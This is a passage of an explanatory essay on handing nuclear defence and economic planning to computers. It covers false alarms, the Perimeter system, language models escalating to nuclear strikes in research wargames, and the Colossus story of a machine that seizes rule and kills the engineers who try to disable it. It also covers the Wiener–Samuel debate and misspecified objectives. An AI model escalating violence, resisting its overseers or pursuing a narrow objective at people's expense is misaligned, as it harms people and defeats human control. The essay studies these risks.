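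The largest reported handover of skilled work is still the 26 per cent of Anthropic's own AI research that Claude "led" in August under human supervision. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much leading was involved. AI research suits an agent unusually well because much of it is code, a test can often show within hours whether a change worked, and the supervisors are experts on the system they supervise. A finance ministry has none of these advantages. But if agents come to lead most of the work of improving agents, the shop results of 2026 could be out of date long before a finance ministry has to decide.

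## Handing nuclear defence to computers

A general who expects a missile attack may accept a computer that is only faster than people, not better, because a sound decision is useless if it comes after the missiles land. A finance ministry has time to wait until a computer is better than its officials. The need for speed is why nuclear defence was the other example in *Life*, where Darrach counted it among the Pentagon's reasons to delegate. Rivalry adds to the pressure, as in Cade's argument about nations.

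Computers already did part of the work by 1970. Since 1958 the US Air Force had run an air-defence network called SAGE, whose computers combined radar reports, tracked aircraft and steered fighters towards them. In 1969 President Nixon approved Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming warheads. One of its missiles, Sprint, was meant to hit a warhead in the last seconds of its fall. Nobody can aim by hand at something moving several kilometres a second, so officers could decide beforehand whether to let Safeguard fire, but a computer had to control the interception.

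The case for speed is similar in missile defence and retaliation, but a mistaken retaliation would do far more harm. A mistake by Safeguard would have wasted an interceptor and set off a small nuclear explosion high over North America. A mistaken retaliation would kill millions of people in another country and provoke the attack it was supposed to answer.

### The minutes available

A missile from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In 1970 American warning radars could detect it only in the second half of its flight, which gave about 15 minutes' notice. Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust have since roughly doubled the notice. The Air Force launched the first of its main series of these satellites on 6 November 1970, two weeks before *Life* printed the warning. The table below divides up the time in round numbers, and specialists' estimates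 for each step differ by several minutes.

| Step | Silo in Russia (30-minute flight) | Submarine near the coast (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Officers judge whether the report is credible | 4 | 4 |
| Staff reach the president and brief him | 5 | 5 |
| The order goes out, crews launch, and the missiles get clear | 8 | 8 |
| **Left for the decision** | **11** | **none (7 minutes short)** |

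Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to answer "a blip on a radar scope". The eleven minutes in the table would also shrink if officers waited for radar to confirm what the satellite had detected, as a careful officer would want to do. The radars cannot see the missiles until about minute 15, and if the staff wait until then to brief the president, he has 2 minutes left. Against the submarine's missile he has no time at all. A computer that judged the report instantly and consulted nobody could still launch the missiles in response with 2 minutes to spare.

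The deadline comes from a policy called *launch on warning*, which means firing one's own missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The policy is meant to save missiles in silos, whose locations the enemy knows. A country that can bear to lose those missiles can wait, because its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate the next day. The United States keeps launch on warning as an option but has not committed to it. A government that thinks the policy leaves too little time to decide could therefore give it up, which would probably be easier than building a machine it could trust with the decision. But if the government waits, the attack may kill everyone with the authority to order a reply.

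How much people give up also depends on what the computer does in those minutes. It may *fire*, launching weapons without further human action; *advise*, recommending a response but leaving the order to a person; or *filter*, turning raw signals into what leaders see, such as a line on a screen reporting 200 missiles. Even a computer that only filters limits human control, because a president with six minutes and a single screen can decide only about what is on the screen. He is in a weaker position than the loan officer who nearly always agreed with her program, because she could ask to see the file.

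### Colossus and press-button peace

The British novelist D. F. Jones wrote about a computer that fires missiles in *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Charles Forbin, the computer's designer, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences so that no saboteur or frightened officer can interfere with it. The American president gives it control of the country's missiles and assures the public that a machine without fear or temper cannot start a war on impulse.

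Colossus soon announces that there is another system like it, Guardian, which the Soviet Union has built in secret, and asks for a line to it. The two machines exchange simple arithmetic, then mathematics that nobody has seen before, and finally communicate in a language their makers can't follow. When the two governments cut the line, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, in the film soon enough to save the American target but not the Soviet one. Forbin's colleagues then try to disable the warheads one at a time under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus notices, and in the film it explodes missiles in their silos while the engineers are working on them. It offers the world a choice between plenty under its rule and "the peace of unburied death".

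This story includes every step of Minsky's scenario, down to humans surviving only as long as the machine allows, and it reached cinemas some months before the *Life* article. Jones also avoids the weakest step in Darrach's version, in which the machine writes a program that cancels its ethics. Colossus's makers told it to prevent war, and it concludes that the way to do so is to rule the people who start wars. The next section explains how a faithful machine could reach such a result.

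The speed of events makes the plot less plausible. Colossus becomes a genius within days of being switched on, the fastest form of Good's intelligence explosion, and the two governments hand over everything at once. Real delegation usually leaves time for somebody to notice a problem. But sealing the computer inside a mountain makes sense as a deterrent. If an officer can override the computer, an enemy may hope that he will hesitate, or may bribe him. Sealing it off makes the threat believable, but also prevents anyone from reversing the mistake.

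*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions a more hopeful use for such machines, a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. The name plays on "push-button war", a common phrase at the time. Good also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine.

Colossus and Guardian cooperate across the Cold War border better than diplomats do, but cooperation between computers protects people only if people set the terms. A more limited form of cooperation could still be useful. On 25 January 1995, a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the notice never reached the crews, and officers activated the briefcase through which President Yeltsin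 could have authorised a launch. A shared display of expected launches might have cleared up the mistake in seconds. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened.

### Four false alarms

Computers have filtered nuclear warnings since 1960, and they gave a false alarm almost at once. On 5 October 1960, days after a new American radar started work at Thule in Greenland, computers at NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. By some accounts they gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The alarm lasted minutes, though accounts are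 vague about how many.

On 9 November 1979, somebody at NORAD mistakenly fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system, and screens there, at the bomber command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

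On 3 June 1980 screens at the bomber command showed two missiles on their way, and then many more. NORAD's own displays didn't match, and the numbers kept changing in a way that no real attack would produce. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked with the sensor stations, as they had in November, and dismissed the alarm a few minutes later. It came back on 6 June, while engineers were looking for the cause. They traced it to a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages to the command posts. The routine messages gave the number of missiles detected as zero, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

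Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that during one of these alarms a military aide woke Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates connects the call with the training data, but that alarm happened later in the morning in Washington, so the hour fits June 1980 better.

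In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated one American missile launch and then four more, with its highest level of confidence. The duty officer in the bunker near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it would not yet have detected real missiles. Petrov told the BBC many years later that 23 minutes passed before he was sure the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

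Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His job was to report to his superiors, who might also have doubted the alarm. He was part of the process for screening out false alarms, which worked because it included a person who used his own judgment.

In 1979 and 1980, officers compared a display with the sensors behind it, a comparison a computer could make faster. Slemon and Petrov instead relied on a general idea of how wars start, which no warning computer of the time had. A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about how wars start, so someone might reasonably propose adding one as a further check. It would have to be able only to hold back an attack, but people would be tempted to let it speed one up as well.

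These are also only the alarms that people survived to write about, and human judgment has failed when the computer was right. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress believed it was descending towards them. Requiring a person to decide does not guarantee a good decision, and it helps least when that person already expects an attack.

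### How likely an alarm is to be real

Slemon and Petrov were right that their alarms were false, but they would usually have been right even without knowing where Khrushchev was or counting missiles. When attacks are very rare, nearly all alarms are false, even from an excellent warning system.

Suppose that an attack comes once in 100 years on average, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it also gives one serious false alarm a year. Over 10,000 years there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which set off the alarm, and 10,000 false alarms. Of 10,099 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1 per cent. With *r* for attacks per year, *d* for the share detected and *f* for false alarms per year, the probability that an alarm is real is

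*rd* / (*rd* + *f*).

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An engineer who says that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks is giving *d*, but the president needs the whole fraction. People easily confuse the two, and a screen that reads "99.9 per cent certain" makes this mistake more likely.

One false alarm a year is a reasonable assumption. In a 1980 report to the US Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks, though most went no further. The attack rate is a guess, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

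Even if better engineering made false alarms a hundred times rarer, one a century instead of one a year, an alarm would still be slightly more likely to be false than real. At that rate, a machine that fired at every alarm would have about a 39 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake within 50 years.

A second, independent sensor is far more effective. Suppose radar confirms 95 per cent of the real attacks that the satellites detect, but only 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms. About 94 real alarms and 10 false ones then pass the check, so a confirmed alarm is real about 90 per cent of the time. This benefit depends mostly on the sensors being independent. If they share a computer, and a fault in it makes them wrong together in 1 false alarm out of 10, then 1,000 false alarms pass and a confirmed alarm is real only about 9 per cent of the time. The training data of 1979 was that kind of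 fault, since it put the same attack on every command post's screen. It did not reach the sensor stations, so the officers could check the attack against them.

This calculation is for an ordinary year. In a month of severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 5 per cent. If false alarms are no more common than before, an alarm in that month has a 37 per cent chance of being real, and nobody could dismiss it. Petrov's alarm came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. A system that fires automatically would be most tempting in such a month, when each side has reason to fear that the other will strike first. Mistakes are also more likely then, because both sides are moving forces and the sensors have more activity to misread.

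### The Soviet Perimeter system

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other country to letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in January 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leadership in Moscow. David Hoffman describes how it worked in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing largely on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped develop it.

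The leadership could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It then monitored the communication links with the General Staff and a network of sensors that registered the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the links were dead and the sensors indicated that bombs had gone off on Soviet soil, the authority to launch passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they crossed the country, the rockets would send launch orders to the surviving missiles, which would launch without any action by their own crews.

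The sensing was automatic, and so was nearly everything after the command rockets launched. People decided whether to switch the system on, and a separate crew in a bunker decided whether to fire the rockets. The designers had considered a version without the crew, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. It is less clear how freely the crew could have decided. The officers would have been cut off from everyone, with instruments indicating that their country was being destroyed and orders covering exactly this case. They might have refused, but their decision would hardly have counted as deliberation.

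Perimeter nevertheless had a cautious purpose, and Yarynich defended it on those grounds. A leader who fears that a first strike will leave him unable to reply is under pressure to launch on warning. If he knows that retaliation will happen anyway, he can switch the system on and wait to see whether the warning is false. Nuclear explosions are also much harder to mistake than missile launches, because they shake the ground, while moonrise and sunlit clouds do not. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not frighten the Americans, but it could still calm Soviet leaders.

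No Soviet leader ever had to make the choice, so it is impossible to say whether Perimeter would have calmed anyone. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed. Western accounts disagree about how much of it is automatic today.

Two American writers on nuclear policy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar for the United States in 2019. They argued that new weapons were shortening warning times so much that the country might need an automated, AI-based system to detect an attack and direct the response. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back from using AI.

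### Language models in simulated crises

Officials might now turn to language models, and researchers have begun to test how these behave as advisers or commanders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early test published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, studied five models. Each played all the leaders in a world of eight invented countries, choosing actions from a list over 14 turns. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

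In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer and more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and 3 against copies of themselves. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numerical severity ratings.

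At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened the other's homeland in 76 per cent. No model picked any of the eight options that involved making a concession. The most conciliatory move they made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

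All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, which a rule of the game then raised to the maximum. One of those moves was a set of strikes that GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Payne had included the rule to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts, and it took effect at least once in 86 per cent of the games.

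In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne suggests that its training had raised the threshold for violence without ruling it out. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

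News coverage made the result sound worse than it was. The figure in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* is the share of games in which either side used tactical nuclear weapons at least once, and games could last 40 turns. The headline suggests that a model chose nuclear weapons on 19 turns out of 20. The figure may also include some moves that the accident rule escalated, since Payne's totals for all-out war do.

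The game also rewarded escalation. A side won by gaining territory or knocking out its opponent, no real people died, and the model that held back lost. The instructions included lines such as "this opportunity may not come again", which appeared in Claude's reasoning as a reason to press on. A person playing to win under those rules might have used nuclear weapons too. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which, by his summary, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

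Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that people misunderstand the purpose of such games. Wargames are a way to study human judgment under pressure, and when models play them, the results are about models. They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to end a limited nuclear war, so the texts available for training contain many more examples of escalation than of de-escalation.

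A small experiment points to a different cause. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. With no set goals, the two sides avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the experimenters gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When Red was then told to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. Because the models were the same throughout, the training texts alone cannot explain the difference, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which of the two changes mattered.

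The two explanations are compatible. A model may have learned many ways to escalate and use them only when its objective calls for it. This matters to anyone considering such a model for nuclear defence, because a real crisis would bring both a demand to win and a deadline. GPT-5.2 would have appeared the safest of the three models if they had been tested only in calm conditions.

Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs [large language models] should make nuclear decisions", but this does not rule out using them for advice. Common Dreams quotes Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. He added that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. At the time, in February 2026, the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to lift restrictions that kept Claude from making final decisions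 on military strikes.

The games can also serve as advice. If a staff runs a thousand simulated crises and shows the minister that firmness worked in 800 of them, the models have influenced policy even though no one delegated a decision to them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended wargames the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A model that tends to assume threats succeed would produce evidence that they do. Matlin argues that no such game should inform plans, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now these games should be used to look for failures in the models.

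### What governments have promised

Governments' promises have mostly been about computers launching nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the United States and China had said so together. Because this covers only the decision itself, a government could comply with that wording while a computer compiled the warning, estimated the enemy's intentions and gave the president a single recommended option.

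France and Britain have promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy used almost the same words. If governments take the word "informing" seriously, the promise also covers the advice and filtering that come before a decision. But computers have processed the warning data since 1960, so the promise can hardly mean that people will do this work alone. It probably means that a person checks what the computer produces, and the value of that check depends on what the person can compare it with.

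In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. The declaration carries no penalty. Members of both parties had introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

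The wording at the United Nations has been broader, and nuclear powers have supported it much less. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour.

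Britain and France thus voted against a text that cites their own policy with approval. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whereas the US–China statement mentions only the decision to use the weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The General Assembly's reasons include shorter time to respond, false outputs, and people's habit of trusting automated systems too much. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but a state that already uses computers throughout its warning network may still be reluctant to accept a demand it could immediately be accused of breaking.

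Diplomats issued statements in 2026 but agreed on no binding rule. The five-yearly conference to review the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October an Indian delegate told the UN that his country supports the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about the use of AI in both command and early warning, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

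## Why a machine in charge might work against the people it serves

In *Life*, Darrach described a catastrophe that begins when a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defence rates "its own efficiency above its ethical obligation". He thought this could happen without malice, as "merely a matter of computer creativity overcoming external restraints". The computer looks for better ways to do its job, and when an ethical rule is in the way, it gets around the rule as it would any other obstacle.

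Darrach's version requires a machine that can reach and cancel its own rules. But a machine could put efficiency ahead of ethics without changing its program, because efficiency is much easier to measure. An economist can count tonnes of steel per worker, but there is no comparable measure of ethical obligation. If people give a machine a numerical measure of efficiency and only a vague instruction about ethics, it may favour efficiency from the day they switch it on. The makers of Colossus made this sort of mistake when they told it to prevent war but did not tell it to protect freedom.

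Wiener made this argument ten years before the *Life* article. Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written the program Wiener used as his main example, published a reply four months after Wiener's argument appeared.

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) thought that machines already exceeded some of their designers' limits and could be "both effective and dangerous" as a result. He wanted readers to give up the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, which led many to conclude that people can always step in and change what it does.

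Samuel's program, which played checkers, was one of these machines. Such a program rates a possible move by adding up features of the position it leads to, each multiplied by a weight. Between games it reviews its record and changes the weights to favour positions that occurred in games it won. In his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener illustrates this with three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Their weights might be 9, 4 and 4 at one time and 10, 3 and 2 at another. Suppose a move gains one point of command and loses three pieces. It scores 9 − 12 = −3 with the first weights and 10 − 6 = 4 with the second. A program that used to avoid such sacrifices may now make them, though nobody programmed it to.

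After 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat their programmers. The programmers had chosen the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they could not predict the programs' moves.

Wiener's first worry was that machines would act faster than people could understand them. Even if people can eventually understand any machine, he wrote, understanding that comes after the machine has finished its task is no help. He compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory may be able to stop it. But if he has programmed it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

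Wiener also worried about the purpose people give the machine. He expected that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive, so the machine would have to learn from a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything people cared about, including national survival. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), a U.S. News & World Report interview from a month before his death, he said a computer could "win the war technically and destroy everything."

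Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a charm to wish for £200, and their son's employer then pays them that sum as compensation for his death. People can normally correct a badly phrased request once they see partial results. Wiener wrote that people using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

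Safety devices would not remove the need to foresee dangers. Wiener accepted that engineers can design a pump to fail harmlessly, by emptying instead of exploding, if they have foreseen the explosion. He did not think they could guard against a danger that nobody had recognised.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its main passages. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

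Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that some problems ought, "in all justice", to go to machines. He told *Fortune* that programs would one day change their own rules and even design more powerful machines, as Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* But he thought people would stay in control, because a machine could do none of this until people had shown it how, and showing it would take more understanding than the machine itself displayed. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought people were about as likely to build a reasonable copy of the brain's connections as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night.

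Wiener dealt with the same objection in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in everything the checkers program did. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it, and for a time it beat him rather consistently. (Samuel took some further instruction in checkers and started winning again.)

The two men disagreed less than their language suggests. Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will. The monkey's paw has no will, so it cannot tell that the couple would rather have their son. Wiener also blamed people. He said in the 1964 interview that it would be suicide, not assassination, if human beings allowed machines to become smarter than themselves.

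Samuel's claim that the machine acts on the programmer's intentions *as specified* is compatible with the danger because, as Wiener complained, people often specify something other than what they intend. The factory that bankrupts its owner does exactly what he specified, so it does not contradict Samuel. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can also cause trouble. Colossus's makers specify peace, and Colossus derives the subsidiary aim of ruling the world. People are often surprised by what follows from things they have said, yet Samuel seems to have assumed that they would accept an aim derived from their instructions.

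Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he drafted comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper but accused Wiener of later developing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In another draft, dated a day later, Samuel complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

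That draft also quotes the younger Wiener, who wrote that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. Samuel adds that this conclusion is still valid. It also fairly summarizes Wiener's 1960 argument.

### Which claims have held up

As Samuel said, computers had done far more good than harm by 1981. That counts against anyone who had expected disaster by then, but it does not test Wiener's argument. Wiener warned about putting learning machines in charge of actions that people could not undo, and as far as is known, nobody had yet done that.

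Samuel's claim that people must understand more than the machines they build has proved wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. None of its builders could have beaten him. They knew how to make a program learn Go, which didn't require them to play at that level. Similarly, the makers of today's language models understand the training procedure in detail but often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer.

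Samuel's exception also turned out to be important. AlphaGo and language models are neural networks, large collections of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Nobody had to copy a brain to build them. Burck supported Samuel's doubts by estimating that a copy would cost over $1 quintillion. But at his prices of 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection, his figures of 10 billion cells with 100 connections each give about $10 billion.

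Wiener's point about speed has held up better, and the slow inquiry into the 2010 share crash supports it. He also reported his friends' guess that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating 23 years later, in 1983. As far as outsiders know, no government has given a learning machine the authority to start a nuclear war. But Payne's war games, which rewarded language models for taking territory, came close to the arrangement Wiener described.

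His argument has one large gap. The stories show that a wrong purpose can lead to disaster, but a reader could reasonably expect a slightly wrong purpose to give slightly wrong results. People live with imperfect instructions all the time, usually without disaster.

### A planner that counts only output

Some of Wiener's contemporaries had noticed that imperfect instructions tend to leave out important considerations. Burck cites David Johnson and Arthur Kobler of Seattle, who worried that officials would choose the route of a new road by a routine calculation of physical factors, without considering how ugly the road would be. The selling program of 2010 similarly had a target for trading volume but none for price.

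A machine's *objective* is the measure that people build or train it to increase. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an incomplete objective. In the model, the objective covers only some of the features of the world that people care about, and all the features draw on limited resources. The paper gives the conditions under which a machine that keeps improving its score will make people worse off without limit. Roughly, the machine takes resources away from whatever the objective leaves out, because losing those features doesn't lower its score.

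Suppose a government puts a machine in charge of the economy and tells it to maximise output. Each adult has 100 waking hours a week, divided between *g* hours making goods, *w* hours keeping the water clean and *l* hours of leisure, so *g* + *w* + *l* = 100. People would be best off with 40 hours on goods, 10 on water and 50 of leisure. Let their wellbeing be

*W* = 100 × (*g*/40)⁰·⁴ × (*l*/50)⁰·⁵ × (*w*/10)⁰·¹,

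which reaches its maximum of 100 at that division. The three terms multiply, so no quantity of goods makes up for having no leisure at all or no clean water. The planner never sees *W*. Its objective is *g*.

| | Hours making goods | Hours on clean water | Hours of leisure | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the planner | 20 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| First change | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Second change | 55 | 5 | 40 | 95 |
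| Third change | 79 | 1 | 20 | 66 |
| Fourth change | 98.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 13 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country starts out poor, so the planner does a lot of good at first. After the second change it is already making things worse, but people are still better off than before it took over (95 against 90), so a minister who compared those two figures would call it a success. The planner keeps going because an hour of work adds the same amount to output whether people have 60 hours of leisure left or one.

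The index in the table cannot fall below zero. The logarithm of *W* ranks every outcome in the same order but has no lowest value. If wellbeing is measured this way instead, it falls without limit as leisure and clean water approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result takes this form.

A partial repair does not help much. Suppose the government notices the dirty water and adds clean water to the objective, in exactly the right proportion to goods. The objective now includes two of the three things people care about, but still omits leisure. The planner therefore assigns 80 hours to goods, 20 to water and none to leisure, and *W* is again zero.

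An objective can also go wrong by including something it should not. *Life*'s phrase about a computer's "own efficiency" suggests this mistake, because people value efficiency for what it produces, not for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can go for a large reward, *M*, or stay at a stepping stone on the way to it. Going for the reward commits the agent to a very long wait before it can try again. The objective mistakenly gives some credit for the stepping stone, so staying there earns an average of *M*/20 a day. If *M* is 100 and each attempt takes 1,000 days, going for the large reward earns 0.1 a day and staying at the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and people get nothing they wanted. Similarly, an economic planner that got a little credit for building factories could keep building them and never make shoes.

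### When the result fails

The planner in the table does so much damage partly because of the assumption that clean water takes time or money. If it took neither, the planner would have no reason to give it up. Leaving something out of an objective is harmless when it does not compete with anything the objective includes.

Something left out of the machine's objective may also be useful to the machine. Exhausted people make mistakes, and people with cholera don't go to work. If output peaks at 70 hours of work, with at least 3 hours spent on water, the planner stops there and leaves 27 hours of leisure. Wellbeing is then about 81, which is lower than before the planner but far above zero. People get as much rest as makes them productive, and have no say in how much that is. This protection depends on the economy needing healthy workers. If robots did the work, people would have plenty of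 leisure, but the planner would have no reason of its own to leave them clean water.

A planner does not have to maximise output. A government could tell it to raise output to 40 and stop, which would be perfect in this example, but only because someone already knows that 40 is about right, or at least not disastrous. Legal minimums, such as one for leisure, would also help if lawmakers remembered to set one for everything that mattered.

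Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two other changes can lead to better results. The first is to have the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the machine takes account of what it would otherwise disturb. The planner could not follow an instruction to raise output and leave everything else exactly as it is, however, because every extra hour of work has to be taken from something else. The second is to let people revise the objective as they go. If the planner makes one change a year and parliament reviews it annually, people will probably notice the shorter weekends and dirtier rivers after the second change, when wellbeing is still 95. If it makes all its changes in a weekend, the review will come too late, which is the problem with speed that Wiener described.

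Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) questioned the theory's relevance to real settings and found its conditions hard to interpret, though the conference's summary of the reviews described the paper as formalising an important issue in a novel way. The doubt about real settings is fair, because in a real country people go on strike, owners sue, and a planner that can only give advice cannot push anything to its limit. The result is best understood as a tendency that grows with the machine's power and speed, both of which grow as people delegate more.

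People also work from incomplete instructions every day without doing each other serious harm. A gardener whose contract says "clear the yard" does not cut down the neighbour's tree. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares machine objectives to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known can never cover every case. People fill the gaps with a shared sense of what is wrong, and they consider the consequences of acting wrongly even when the contract does not mention them. The paper concludes that AI systems will need to do this too, and that errors in objectives are inherent to the problem, not merely the result of poor engineering.

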